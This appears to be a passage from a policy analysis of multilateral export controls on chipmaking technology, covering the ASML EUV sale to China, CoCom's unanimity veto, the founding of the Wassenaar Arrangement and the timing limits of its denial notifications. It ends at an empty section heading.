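In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML, the Dutch company that makes the world's most advanced lithography machines, to ship one of them to a Chinese customer. The machine cost about $150 million and used extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the very fine circuits needed in the fastest processors. ASML has never named the buyer, but the Nikkei Asian Review and other outlets identified it as SMIC, by then China's biggest chipmaker. The sale needed a licence because lithography equipment was on Wassenaar's list, but the Dutch government decided whether to grant it.

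Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, published in January 2020 and based largely on unnamed sources, reports that American officials first looked for a way to block the sale themselves. US rules covered many high-technology goods shipped to China from other countries if American components made up more than 25% of the value. According to the article, the Commerce Department audited the EUV machine and found that its American content fell short of that share.

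The United States then had to persuade the Dutch. Defence officials from the two countries discussed the risks several times, including at meetings in the Dutch embassy in Washington in late 2018 and January 2019. In June, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo visited the Netherlands and urged the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, to block the sale. ASML's licence expired unused on 30 June.

Rutte visited the White House on 18 July. The deputy national security adviser, Charles Kupperman, raised the sale with the Dutch delegation, and the Americans gave Rutte an intelligence report on what might follow if China acquired the technology. The Dutch authorities would normally have considered a renewal within eight weeks of the licence's expiry, but they issued no new licence in that time. When Reuters published its account, ASML was still waiting for a decision on a new application.

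Reuters concluded that the pressure appeared to have worked. The sequence of events supports this, although the White House meeting came after the licence had expired and so could have affected only the renewal. The Dutch government gave no reasons, and a foreign ministry spokeswoman said that it had sovereign discretion over such licences and would not discuss individual cases. Dutch officials might have changed their minds without American urging, but nothing in the public account suggests that they were about to.

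Wassenaar played a small but useful part in the outcome. The Dutch trade journalist van Gerven noted in *ASML forced to put Chinese EUV order on hold after US pressure* that the United States had no formal means of stopping ASML but could appeal to the Arrangement. It could appeal only to shared purposes, because no Wassenaar body can overrule a national licensing decision. However, the machine already required a licence because it was on the common list. Without that requirement, there would have been no licence to let lapse, and ASML could have shipped the machine unless the Dutch government found another legal basis for intervening.

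The case shows how easily a government can use its discretion to deny technology. The Dutch government did not need the consent of other members, including Russia, or a collective finding that China was a threat, and it did not even have to issue a formal refusal. By ASML's account, the result has lasted. Reuters reports that the company has since denied selling an EUV machine to China.

Yet the same government had approved the sale in 2018 under the same paragraph of the Initial Elements. Both decisions were consistent with its commitments, and a later cabinet could have reversed the decision again. ASML kept shipping earlier-generation equipment to China and expected its sales there to grow in 2020.

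Later agreements have been fragile too. Fortune (2025) reports, citing two senior Biden officials, that the Dutch had reached a handshake agreement with Washington to limit the maintenance of chipmaking equipment in China, then hesitated after Donald Trump won the 2024 election. Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the chairman of the House China committee was still asking the State Department to press the Dutch, this time over older ASML machines.

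### Is discretion the decisive weakness?

All four regimes in GAO's comparison leave implementation to national discretion, so paragraph II.3 alone may not explain Wassenaar's failures in these cases. The Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological items, expects a member to consult before approving an export that another member has refused, but the decision remains with the government considering the export.

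Some of these regimes have nevertheless contributed to denial. State Department officials credited the Missile Technology Control Regime with helping to end ballistic missile programmes in Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, South Africa and Taiwan. The officials had a stake in the regime's reputation, and GAO cautioned that governments had used other tools at the same time. Still, the regime relies on national discretion, so its reported contribution suggests that discretion alone does not make a supplier group ineffective.

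Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group still make their own licensing decisions, but with less discretion. Since 1992 its members have agreed to supply nuclear material and equipment only to countries that accept international inspection of all their nuclear facilities. An exporting government can check whether a buyer meets that condition much more easily than it can decide whether a purchase is destabilising.

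Russia shipped fuel to India's Tarapur reactors in January 2001 despite the condition, citing a safety exemption. A month earlier, 32 of 34 members had declared the shipment inconsistent with Russia's commitments. Because the criterion was firm, other governments could clearly see the breach and had grounds to protest. When the United States complained about Aixtron's sale to the Hebei institute, it had no comparable rule to cite, and Germany could reply that it had used its own judgement, as the Initial Elements allowed.

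The deeper difference is that members of the nuclear and chemical regimes broadly agree that the weapons in question should not spread, whereas GAO found no such agreement among Wassenaar's members about China's chip industry in 2002. Moving licensing decisions to a committee would not have created that agreement. If Wassenaar's members had put the Hebei sale to a majority vote, they would probably have approved it. The United States could have stopped the sale only under a procedure like CoCom's, in which a single objection was enough to block an export.

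A buyer's chance of approval also depends on the number of suppliers. Suppose that five governments each refuse 90% of a certain kind of order and decide independently. All five will refuse a buyer who applies to each of them about 59% of the time (0.9^5), and at least one will approve the other 41% of the time. With a single supplier, the buyer would be approved only 10% of the time. Real governments do not decide independently. Shared intelligence can make their decisions more alike, while the chance to win a sale that a competitor has lost can make them differ.

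National discretion is a serious weakness when several members can supply an item and disagree about the buyer. The American refusal to supply the Hebei institute failed because the institute could turn to a second supplier. National discretion does much less harm when the members agree, or when only one of them makes the item. ASML was the only company making EUV machines, so the United States had only one government to persuade.

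## CoCom's veto over individual exports and why it was dropped

Unlike Wassenaar's members, CoCom governments reviewed one another's sales of embargoed goods before licensing them. They set up this procedure in November 1949 and began using it in January 1950. In 1993 they agreed to give it up, although the United States wanted to keep its main features in the new regime.

### How a request went through the committee

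*Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a chapter of a 1979 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), describes how CoCom ruled on individual exports. A company that wanted to sell an embargoed item to a proscribed country applied to its own government. If the government supported the sale, it asked CoCom for an exception. Delegates considered these requests once a week in Paris, and each member recommended full approval, partial approval or refusal. The committee could grant an exception only if its members were unanimous.

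Some listed items could go by an easier route. The National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*, part of the 1987 study of American controls, distinguishes three classes of case:

- **National discretion.** The exporting government could approve certain less advanced items alone. In the 1970s one section of the industrial list also let members sell freely, provided they monitored the end use and reported the sale to CoCom.
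- **Favourable consideration.** The case went to the committee, but members were disposed to approve it if it met certain conditions, such as limits on the end user.
- **General exceptions.** Any other embargoed item needed full consideration and the consent of every member.

In a parliamentary answer, a British minister explained that the members decided unanimously even which licences belonged in the first class, those a government could issue at its own discretion (Hansard, 1984). Governments still disagreed about which class a product belonged to, because they interpreted the technical limits differently.

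The limits also changed as technology advanced. In the 1970s the US president raised the ceiling for an "easy access" procedure for computers from 8 million to 32 million bits per second, according to a directive reproduced in the CIA's *U. S. Policy on the Export of Computers to Communist Countries*.

CoCom's rules called for a decision within 18 days. If there was none, the committee rescheduled the case for two weeks later, and the requesting member could then allow further weekly extensions. The United States broke these limits more than any other member. Its officials sent each request to a working group from several departments and referred disagreements to more senior committees. OTA cites a GAO review of 76 requests from 1977, which found that the American delegation often could not explain why its government was taking so long. Some US export control officials didn't know the deadlines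 existed.

### An unwritten rule

The veto had no legal force. CoCom's *Record of Discussion on the Revision of the Strategic Export Controls* (1959) shows that when delegates discussed a new text for the exceptions procedure in January 1959, they disagreed about who should make the final decision. Britain put on record that the decision to export rested "exclusively with the exporting country", and Denmark, Italy, Japan and West Germany supported this view.

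The American delegate did not deny any country's sovereign right to decide, but said that unanimity had been fundamental to the committee's work and that breaches could endanger the controls. The German delegate expected members to follow the "unwritten rule of unanimity" in practically every case.

CoCom's members therefore had much the same formal freedom as Wassenaar's members have under paragraph II.3. But CoCom's members asked the others before licensing a sale and nearly always accepted the answer. A State Department official told OTA that governments had invoked a "national interest exception", which let them go ahead despite a refusal, only about 12 times in about 30 years.

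Far more often, a government kept a difficult case away from the committee. It could decide that the sale did not need CoCom's approval, or take it up directly with other governments at a high level, as Britain did when it first proposed selling Harrier jets to China.

### Two British computers for Serpukhov

In 1970 International Computers Limited (ICL), which had absorbed nearly all of Britain's computer makers, was trying to sell two 1906A computers to the Institute of High Energy Physics at Serpukhov in the Soviet Union. The United States vetoed the sale because the machines contained American components, according to *Swimming with the coelacanth* (2024), a history of British export controls based on government archives. The Daily Express called the decision "intolerable".

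The prime minister, Edward Heath, discussed the sale with President Richard Nixon in December 1970. In a later message, Heath reminded Nixon of a remark at Camp David that such a sale meant much more to the smaller British economy than to the American one. Nixon took two months to reply but gave way. In July 1971 Heath told Parliament that the United States had withdrawn its objection (Hansard, 1971). The computers were worth more than £5 million, and the contract would include conditions to ensure that the institute used them only for peaceful purposes.

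The Americans also wanted Britain to support "tight controls" on computers in the next review of CoCom's lists. Their veto delayed the sale and won them some concessions, but did not prevent it.

The United States could have made ICL's sale difficult even without CoCom. American law required a US licence to re-export American goods and components, and ICL bought parts from several American companies, including Motorola and Fairchild.

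The British government had considered defying a refusal before. In 1969, when ICL hoped to supply a computer to Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency, Harold Wilson's government decided that ministers should meet to consider exporting it anyway if the United States refused. British officials judged that the Americans would rather make an exception than risk the whole control system. The United States could lose that system if it vetoed too many of its allies' sales, so it had a reason to compromise on individual cases.

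### How often the committee refused

OTA's study gives the outcome of every recorded request between 1974 and 1977:

| Year | Requests | Approved | Refused | Withdrawn | Pending | Requests from the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 1,243 | 12 | 16 | 109 | 567 |
| 1975 | 1,798 | 1,646 | 22 | 36 | 94 | 798 |
| 1976 | 1,057 | 884 | 36 | 36 | 101 | 457 |
| 1977 | 1,087 | 836 | 31 | 44 | 176 | 419 |

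CoCom refused 101 of 5,322 requests, or about 2%. In 1977 the United States objected to 30 of the 31 requests that CoCom refused. The figures do not show how often another member also objected. But because the allies were generally more willing to sell, many of these exports would probably have gone ahead without the American veto.

The refusals understate the veto's effect. In 1976 governments withdrew only 36 requests, but these were worth $187 million, more than the $162 million in exports the committee approved that year. Some of these deals may have failed for commercial reasons, but governments may have withdrawn others because they expected an objection. Companies that expected a refusal had little reason to apply at all.

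Even so, the value of sales approved under the exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, before adjusting for inflation, and computers accounted for most of it.

Allies complained that the United States blocked their sales while seeking exceptions for its own companies. The United States made 42% of the requests in these four years, and OTA's count of cases shows that the committee refused none of them. French officials told OTA that some members blocked a rival's product until their own companies could make it.

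A less cynical explanation for the figures is that American companies led the world in computers, which were among the most common items on the embargo list, so they had more reason to ask for exceptions. The United States was also the strictest member and screened its own companies' applications before sending them to Paris, which left the other members little to object to.

The National Academies panel looked for evidence, particularly on its visits to Europe and Asia, that the United States had used the exceptions process for unfair commercial advantage, and found none. But the panel was American, and commercial motives are hard to prove. The allies' suspicion influenced their behaviour whether or not it was justified. In 1969, while ICL was pursuing its Soviet orders, its chairman warned the British government not to let IBM find out how the talks were going, because IBM would try to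 get Washington to delay the licences.

### Sales the veto did not stop

The veto covered only goods that all the members had agreed to embargo. In 1962 the United States wanted to stop its allies from selling large steel pipe for an oil pipeline from the Soviet Union to Eastern Europe. It knew that Britain would not agree in CoCom, so it went through NATO instead. West Germany forced several companies to cancel signed contracts, but Britain, Italy and Japan kept selling similar pipe. OTA concluded that the embargo delayed the pipeline by only a year and encouraged the Soviet Union to expand its own pipe production.

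Members could also stop applying a control they no longer supported. The United States could block a change to the common rules, but it could not make other members enforce the existing ones. During the Korean War, members had adopted stricter controls on China than on the Soviet Union, a gap known as the "China differential". In May 1957, after talks on relaxing the China controls had failed, Britain announced that it would treat the two countries alike. Most other members followed, and the differential ended that year.

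Around 1970, France asked CoCom to let the French computer company CII export its machines to Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Romania and manufacture them there. France went ahead in Romania without approval.

In CoCom's best-known failure, companies deceived their own governments. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines for making ship propellers, and Kongsberg of Norway supplied the computer controls. American officials believed the machines helped the Soviet navy build quieter submarines. The companies had described the equipment as less capable than it was, so no request for an exception reached CoCom in Paris and no other member could object.

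Americans who wanted looser export controls lost momentum when the sales became public in 1987, according to Multinational Monitor (1987). The case supported better enforcement, but it wasn't evidence for or against the veto, because the veto could only work if exporters told the truth.

CoCom members also differed in how carefully they checked exports to countries outside the group, from which a buyer could send goods on to the Soviet bloc. The National Academies panel called these checks "the weakest link in the multilateral system".

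In the 1980s the United States wanted to sell more to China, one of the proscribed countries. CoCom's members agreed in 1985 to process exception requests for China faster. Most American requests had earlier been for sales to the Soviet Union, but now most were for sales to China. West German officials had warned in 1979 that CoCom might disintegrate if it favoured China over other communist countries. CoCom survived, but the change showed how much the embargo depended on American policy, because the veto offered little protection once the member that objected most often stopped objecting.

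### Was it the veto, or the threat and American pressure?

American aid is a rival explanation for CoCom's record. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe was worth about $1.8 billion. Under a later US law, the Battle Act, countries that exported restricted goods to the communist bloc risked losing aid. *Swimming with the coelacanth* reports that the economists Gunnar Myrdal and Gunnar Adler-Karlsson thought the implicit threat of losing aid pressed Western Europe into cooperating.

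This explanation fits the early years well. By 1955 Western Europe's trade with the East was worth more than American aid, and in 1957 Britain felt able to abandon the China differential. But the United States never cut off aid under the Battle Act. Presidents could let aid continue if ending it would harm American security, and they used CoCom's approval of a sale as grounds for doing so. Aid also cannot explain why the allies stayed in CoCom for decades after that aid had shrunk.

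American technology gave the United States more lasting leverage. European computers contained American parts, and West Germany imported enriched uranium from the United States. When a West German company planned to build a nuclear power station at Kaliningrad in the 1970s, the United States and Britain objected in CoCom, and the Germans feared that the United States might also withhold uranium. They abandoned the project in 1976. The official reason was a dispute with the Soviet Union over supplying electricity to West Berlin, so it is unclear how much the objections mattered.

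A shared view of the Soviet threat probably did more than either to hold CoCom together. The National Academies panel found that nobody in the alliance seriously challenged the premise that Soviet purchases of leading Western technology were a significant military danger. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the United States persuaded its allies to allow no exceptions for embargoed exports to the Soviet Union. This went much further than the few dozen refusals a year of the 1970s.

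The allies agreed to control only goods with a fairly direct military use. In January 1982 the Reagan administration tried to widen CoCom's criteria to cover technology less directly relevant to the military balance. A British Treasury paper published by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation records that the other members "overwhelmingly rejected" the proposal. They did agree to update the lists, and over the following years added robotics and equipment for making semiconductors.

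The veto mattered even among governments that feared the same enemy. They still disagreed about particular computers and customers, and the unanimity rule meant that disputed exports were refused. The rule also reassured governments that competitors would face the same limits. One British official wanted to keep CoCom as "an alternative to a general free-for-all among our competitors". Another feared that without CoCom, British companies' efforts to outbid foreign rivals would make it very difficult to run a fair licensing system.

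The end of the Cold War is a rough test of these explanations. In 1993 the United States was still the alliance's strongest economic and military power, and many European products still contained American parts. But the Soviet threat had gone, and the allies were no longer willing to accept the veto.

### What the United States wanted to keep

CoCom's members had already cut the industrial list by a third in 1990, and according to Tech Monitor they agreed a year later to halve the number of items on their core list. In August 1993 the United States announced that it would ease controls on computers. Its delegation did not present the proposals to CoCom until 30 September, according to a British minister's answer to Parliament (Hansard, 1993).

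The United States had new targets in mind for export controls. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq had easily bought Western industrial equipment for its weapons programmes. CoCom had done nothing to stop these purchases because Iraq was not one of its proscribed countries. *Multilateral Arms Transfer Restraint*, by James Lewis, describes what followed. Lewis was one of the American negotiators, so he describes the allies' motives as someone who negotiated opposite them, but he also criticises American tactics.

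George H. W. Bush's administration started two sets of talks. The first, among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, aimed to restrain arms sales to the Middle East and would have had them notify one another before a sale. China withdrew in 1992 after the United States decided to sell F-16 fighters to Taiwan. The second, among the G7 countries, concerned industrial exports to Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea.

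In April 1993 President Bill Clinton complained to President Boris Yeltsin about Russian arms sales to Iran, including three submarines. The Russians asked the United States to end CoCom's restrictions. American officials saw a possible bargain in which Russia would stop selling arms to countries like Iran and join a new regime that combined the two sets of talks. They assumed the regime would keep CoCom's procedures, including the veto.

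### The allies refuse

When American, British, French and German officials met in July 1993, the British proposed ending CoCom at once without replacing it, and the Germans agreed. They thought the end of the Cold War had removed the need for controls beyond those of the existing non-proliferation regimes. The idea of a successor survived because the French argued that an abrupt end could leave gaps in those regimes. The French also warned the Americans not to ask for too much.

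In September, the United States presented its allies in Bonn with a 17-page proposal that kept CoCom's procedures. When the German chair asked each delegation for its view, the allies rejected the proposal as cumbersome and intrusive, but they agreed to keep negotiating a new regime.

The British government was by then offering an alternative. The prime minister, John Major, wrote to Clinton that sensitive exports should be left to national discretion, but that the major suppliers should apply equally tough standards to Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea. *Pages 125-127 from FCO 177-1357* (2023), one of Nonproarchive's summaries of Foreign Office papers, describes the message.

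A British paper on the new arrangements proposed national controls on agreed lists, information exchanges and consultations. It also stated that the arrangements were not directed against any state and would not impede legitimate civil transactions (Nonproarchive, *Pages 40-42 from FCO 177-1357*, 2023). Those promises are now in paragraph I.4 of the Initial Elements. Other drafts, summarised in Nonproarchive's *Pages 27-33 from FCO 177-1303* (2023), already made each transfer the "sole responsibility" of the exporting state, as paragraph II.3 does today.

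On 16 November 1993 CoCom's members agreed in The Hague to end it by 31 March 1994. They broadly agreed that a new arrangement should start at the same time, but a British minister said that the details "remain to be decided" (Hansard). Agreeing to end CoCom before settling its replacement weakened the American position, because governments that wanted national discretion would have it even if the talks failed, while the United States needed an agreement to get anything stronger.

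The Americans' main remaining demand was for prior review, under which a government would tell the others about a proposed export in time for them to object through diplomatic channels. Washington could then have applied pressure before the exporter signed the contract or shipped the goods, though it could not have vetoed the export. By late 1993 the Americans were open to some flexibility on prior notice for dual-use goods, according to Nonproarchive's *Pages 11-13 from FCO 177-1357* (2023).

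They then narrowed their demand several times, proposing prior review for only a few destinations, then for "sensitive goods", and finally for "very sensitive goods". The other governments accepted the lists but not the duty to give notice before a sale. Lewis thinks the two stricter lists now serve "little purpose", although they still determine which refusals members report individually.

Most governments opposed prior review because they expected that the United States could press a smaller ally to cancel a sale, but the ally could not do the same to the United States. Norway had learned this when it tried to stop the Americans from passing Norwegian-made anti-tank weapons to El Salvador, contrary to Norway's export policy. Germany, which had refused to sell Leopard tanks to Saudi Arabia, asked whether the United States would respect that refusal and withhold its own tanks. The Americans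 replied that their global security commitments gave them a unique responsibility to supply arms even when others objected.

This made it harder for the United States to argue for restraint on undercutting, or selling what another member had refused to sell. A rule against it would have applied to American exports too, and Washington would not accept that for arms sales to its security partners. European governments were no more consistent, since they wanted a regime modelled on the Missile Technology Control Regime but without its rule against undercutting or its consultations on sensitive transfers, a position Lewis calls "somewhat disingenuous". The final text included only a much weaker provision on undercutting.

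The allies also disagreed with the United States about China. They saw China as a possible member of the new regime and a fast-growing market, and it did not threaten European security. Some of the strongest supporters of American proposals overall said bluntly that they would not restrict commercial trade with China. During the negotiations, German Chancellor Helmut Kohl led a large trade mission there to promote high-technology exports. Even if members had agreed to review one another's sales in advance, they would probably have approved most civil exports to China.

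The United States then agreed to move the discussion of arms sales to a group of six large exporters, which also included Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Russia. Lewis considers this a serious tactical mistake. The smaller group was supposed to adopt stricter rules, but it excluded Japan, the Netherlands and Norway, which were among the strongest supporters of the American position. France, Germany and Russia together blocked an agreement.

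### What Russia's entry ruled out

Nonproarchive's *Pages 49-50 from FCO 177-1357* (2023) records that Britain wanted Russia to take part from the beginning, so that Russia would not simply be joining a body that CoCom's members had already designed. Japan resisted immediate Russian membership unless China joined as well. The American demand that Russia stop selling arms to Iran kept Russia out until September 1995, when the other governments admitted it along with the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia.

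A regime that included Russia could not openly treat it as a target. In 1993 the State Department drew up a list for a "side agreement" on highly sensitive items that members should not supply to Russia and other sensitive destinations, according to Nonproarchive's *Pages 5-8 from FCO 177-1357* (2023). The Initial Elements contain no such exclusion. CoCom's former members could still refuse to sell these items to Russia, but could no longer use the regime to hold one another to that policy.

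Russia's entry also made an export veto unattractive to the United States. If all members had a veto, Russia would have one too, and it was already asking why American arms sales to Saudi Arabia and Israel were less destabilising than its own sales to Iran. There were hints that a few other governments might block American sales to Taiwan or Israel to win favour with China or Arab states. In CoCom, the United States had shared the veto with allies and had rarely needed to worry about how they would use it.

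A common policy of denying arms to China also became impossible, because China was Russia's largest arms market. The Americans tolerated these sales in exchange for an end to Russian arms sales to Iran.

Russia strengthened the opposition to prior review but did not cause the loss of the veto. The allies had rejected the American proposal in Bonn two years before Russia became a participant in the talks. A successor to CoCom without Russia could have kept restricting technology sales to Moscow, but Britain, France and Germany had already made clear that each government would decide on its own exports.

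## Denial notifications that arrive after the decision

The United States wanted prior review, but Wassenaar's members accepted only a duty to report refusals afterwards, through denial notifications. Under paragraph II.4 of the Initial Elements, the other members remain free to approve a similar sale. In a description of the Arrangement agreed in 1998, the members gave denial reporting the modest purpose of drawing attention to transfers "that may undermine the objectives of the Arrangement". Denial reporting can do more only if the next supplier's government receives the report in time and can recognise the buyer from it.

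### What members report in each tier

Section V and Appendix 2 of the Wassenaar Arrangement's Initial Elements set the following duties for exports to countries outside the Arrangement:

| Tier | Refusals | Deadline | What the report contains | Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic items | In aggregate | Twice a year | Destination country, item, number of licences and units, reason | No report |
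| Sensitive List | One by one | Preferably 30 days, at most 60 | Item, quantity, consignees, agents and end users with addresses, stated end use, reason | In aggregate, twice a year |
| Very Sensitive List | One by one | Preferably 30 days, at most 60 | The same | In aggregate, twice a year |

For a basic item, a government might learn that another member had refused two licences to export three machines to China, and why. It would not learn which companies had ordered them. It also could not tell whether the member had refused two applications out of three or two out of 300, because members do not report their approvals of basic items.

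A report on a Sensitive item is much more useful to a licensing officer, who can search for the buyer by name. The agents' details may help too, since a company refused once can order through a different subsidiary but keep the same freight agent.

The contents listed in Appendix 2 are only "indicative or illustrative", so a government could leave out an agent's name to protect an intelligence source, or add the buyers' names to its half-yearly report on basic items. Members can also send notifications beyond the agreed ones under paragraph II.2, and they can ask for more about a specific transfer through diplomatic channels under paragraph V.6. A government that sees an unexplained refusal in the half-yearly figures can therefore ask who the buyer was, but the other government doesn't have to answer.

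The two stricter lists have the same reporting rules but differ in how carefully members promise to license exports. *The Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies*, an archived US government page, describes how the United States applied the promise of "extreme vigilance". The US government withdrew very sensitive items from several licence exceptions, apart from limited cases involving the European Union, Japan and Canada. Exporters of Sensitive items also had to report certain shipments, which helped the government account for sales that did not need an individual licence.

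### Refusals that members need not report

Members must report a denial only if the export was bound for a non-participating state, such as China, Singapore or the United Arab Emirates. They do not have to report refusing an export to a company in Russia, Turkey or India, because those countries are also members.

This exclusion leaves out some buyers that governments worry about. In October 2025 the United States added 29 entries to its Entity List of foreign parties that face special licence requirements. According to the University of Liège's *Chaudfontaine Newsletter Issue 61* (2025), 19 were in China, nine in Turkey and one in the United Arab Emirates. Washington would have to notify the other members if it refused a listed machine to one of the Chinese companies for reasons relevant to the Arrangement, but not if it refused the same machine to one of the Turkish companies. The exclusion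 is reasonable where members can rely on one another's controls to prevent diversion, but few members would now say they can rely on Russia's.

A government need not report a refusal if it decides that its reasons, such as preserving a commercial lead, are irrelevant to Wassenaar's purposes.

Some blocked sales never produce a refusal. Section V of the Initial Elements covers "licences denied", a term the document does not define. When ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to China expired in June 2019, the Dutch government had not denied anything, and it could keep the new application pending without denying it. On a literal reading, this blocked sale did not require a notification. The same applies when a company does not apply for a licence because officials have quietly advised against it.

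### Which tier chips and chipmaking tools are in

An item's tier determines whether a denial notification identifies the buyer. In the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual Use Goods and Technologies Munitions List* (2022), the Sensitive List's electronics entries cover atomic clocks built for space, as well as microwave amplifiers and transistors, which are used in radars and radio links. Its one entry for chipmaking equipment has been unused since 2011. The Very Sensitive List has no entries for electronics or computers.

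Listed lithography machines are basic items because they are not on the Sensitive List. If a member refuses to sell one to a Chinese chipmaker, the other members receive a line in a half-yearly report that does not name the chipmaker. The Sensitive List's electronics entries do not cover the processors used to train AI models either. If such a processor was on the common list at all, the report of a refusal to supply it would also leave out the buyer's name.

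This placement dates from December 2022 but is probably still current. Every member, including Russia, would have to agree to move lithography machines or processors to a stricter list, and the chair's public summary of the changes agreed in December 2025 includes no such move.

Exporters can find an item's tier in national regulations. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes both stricter lists. The descriptions in its *Supplement No. 6 to Part 774* are "drawn directly" from Wassenaar's Sensitive List, and those in *Supplement No. 7 to Part 774* come from the Very Sensitive List in the same way. The UK government's *UK export control list 2025* (2025) marks items on the two lists with the codes WS and WVS in the margin. Buyers can also read these lists and work out whether one government's refusal is likely to be reported to the next, along with the buyer's name.

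The members' criteria rank items by how directly they contribute to weapons, which is sensible for monitoring military build-ups. But this ranking means members share the least information about the machines that matter most for denying a country advanced chips.

Members who want to share more about chipmaking tools can do so without moving the tools to another list. The Netherlands, Japan and the United States could agree to report each refusal to one another by name within days, while the other members wait for the half-yearly figures. The three countries would then be relying on their own agreement and using Wassenaar only for its description of the machine.

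### Goods that are not on the common list

Paragraph V.1 covers refusals of "items on the List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies". A government that controls a machine only under its own law therefore does not have to tell the other members when it refuses a licence. This matters more as Russia vetoes additions to the list and governments control new items outside it instead.

The European Union has done this on the largest scale. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) records that EU member states informed the Commission on 23 May 2025 that they had all accepted "further commitments" to control additional items. The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* explains that the update covered some risks on which EU governments agreed but the export control regimes could not reach unanimity.

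Several governments had already adopted national controls of their own on emerging technologies. *EU updates dual-use control list*, a briefing by the law firm Hogan Lovells, names France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden. These controls could differ in wording, legal form and coverage.

The Commission adopted its next update on 14 September 2026, and the update took effect on 20 November. According to AEB's *Check your material master*, a guide from a trade software company, additions under entry 3B501 include equipment for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium, for EUV lithography, for EUV masks and for cleaning single wafers. The Commission also expanded the list of integrated circuits in entry 3A501. The Brussels Times reports that the new chip entries include advanced computing circuits with one or more digital processing units, a description that fits many processors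 used for AI.

Bollhalder (2026) points out in *EU-Dual-Use-Kontrollliste*, a guide for Swiss exporters, that some of the update's controls are the EU's own. The entry numbers help show which ones. Wassenaar's entry 3.B.1 is 3B001 on the EU list, but 3B501 does not follow this pattern. A European Commission correction to the Swedish version of 3B501 in the 2025 list shows that the entry was already there that year, the year of the additional commitments. At least most of the chipmaking equipment added in 2026 is therefore probably outside the Wassenaar consensus.

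If the Dutch government refuses to license a machine that falls under 3B501 but not under Wassenaar's list, the Arrangement does not require it to tell Japan, South Korea or the United States, even if their companies make the same kind of machine. The EU's dual-use regulation does require it to tell other EU governments. Wassenaar members outside the EU would depend on a voluntary notification or a private agreement with the Dutch.

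The EU also lets one government act on another's national control list. The Commission published a compilation of these lists in July 2026, and Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains that other member states may then require licences for the listed items. Wassenaar has no comparable procedure. Its members can copy one another's controls, but the Initial Elements do not require them to publish or circulate national additions.

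Controls adopted this way now look like a lasting part of the EU system. In its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), the European Commission says its updates keep the list in line with both the regimes and EU governments' commitments to control additional items "uniformly". It sees a "clear need" to keep its power to amend the list for another five years. If Russia continues to block additions, more of the newest chipmaking tools will be on the EU list but not on Wassenaar's.

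The same gap opens temporarily even when all 42 members agree on a change. They settled the latest changes at the Plenary of 3–4 December 2025, but the EU's version took effect more than eleven months later. Until then, a company in the EU could export a newly listed item without a licence unless another rule already required one. When no licence was required, there was no application to refuse and therefore no denial to report.

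### A refused buyer tries a second supplier

Suppose that on 12 January 2027 one member refuses to let a company sell a machine to a Chinese chipmaker. The chipmaker turns to a manufacturer in a second member country, which applies for a licence on 2 February. The second government takes eight weeks, the time in which the Dutch authorities would normally have considered renewing ASML's licence, and approves the sale on 30 March. What it knows by then depends on the status of the machine:

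| Status of the machine | When the first government must report | What the second government has received by 30 March |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive List | Preferably by 11 February, and by 13 March at the latest | The buyer's name, the stated end use and the reason for refusal |
| Basic item | After the half-year ends on 30 June | Nothing |
| Controlled only under national law | Never | Nothing |

The Initial Elements do not fix the reporting dates, so the example assumes that the first government files a report for each calendar half-year. On that assumption, the report on a basic item arrives at least 92 days after the approval.

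The Sensitive List's deadline works in this example only because the second government is fairly slow. If that government took four weeks, it would approve the sale on 2 March. A notification sent within the preferred 30 days would still arrive in time, but one sent on the last permitted day would arrive 11 days too late. Governments that license quickly are thus the most likely to decide without knowing about an earlier refusal.

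Speeding up the reports on basic items would solve only part of the problem. Suppose instead that the first government refused the machine on 15 June and sent its half-yearly report in early July, while the second government was still considering its own application. The second government would learn that a member had refused a machine of this type to China. But it might have several Chinese applications on file, and the report would not connect the refusal to any of them.

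The missing name matters less when there are few possible buyers. Only a small number of companies can use an advanced lithography machine, so an official who knows the industry might guess the buyer from the type, quantity and date, and could then ask the first government to confirm the guess. Guessing would be much harder for cheaper equipment that hundreds of factories and trading companies buy.

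### What a late notification can still achieve

A government can sometimes stop a sale after approving it. Advanced chipmaking machines take months to build and deliver, and ASML's machine for China had still not shipped when its licence expired in 2019. If a denial notification arrives between approval and delivery, the approving government may be able to suspend the licence if its law allows. Suspending it will be harder once the manufacturer has signed a contract and started work.

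Late notifications can also influence the next decision about the same buyer. A chip factory needs many machines, then spare parts and maintenance for years. An officer who learned in April that another member had refused a buyer in January could look more closely at that buyer's order in September. For Sensitive items, the refusal remains relevant for three years under the rule on undercut notices. For basic items, the officer would first have to find out which company the report concerned.

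If several members report a growing number of refusals for the same type of machine to the same country, the half-yearly totals may indicate a procurement campaign that no single government could see from its own files. A member may also learn from the totals that its licensing differs from that of the others. Members could then discuss the pattern without having to discuss particular companies.

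A denial notification doesn't require other governments to agree with the refusal. It gives them a reason and some facts, and they may decide that the reason is weak. A prompt notification would not necessarily have changed the German view of the sale to the Hebei institute, for example. Notifications are likely to be most useful between governments that already share a policy but don't know about each other's cases.

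Sharing more detail also has a drawback, because Russia receives the notifications too. Section IX requires members to keep them confidential, but a government that distrusts Russia may still give only vague reasons for a denial, which makes the notification less useful to the officials in Tokyo or The Hague who need it.

### How well members comply

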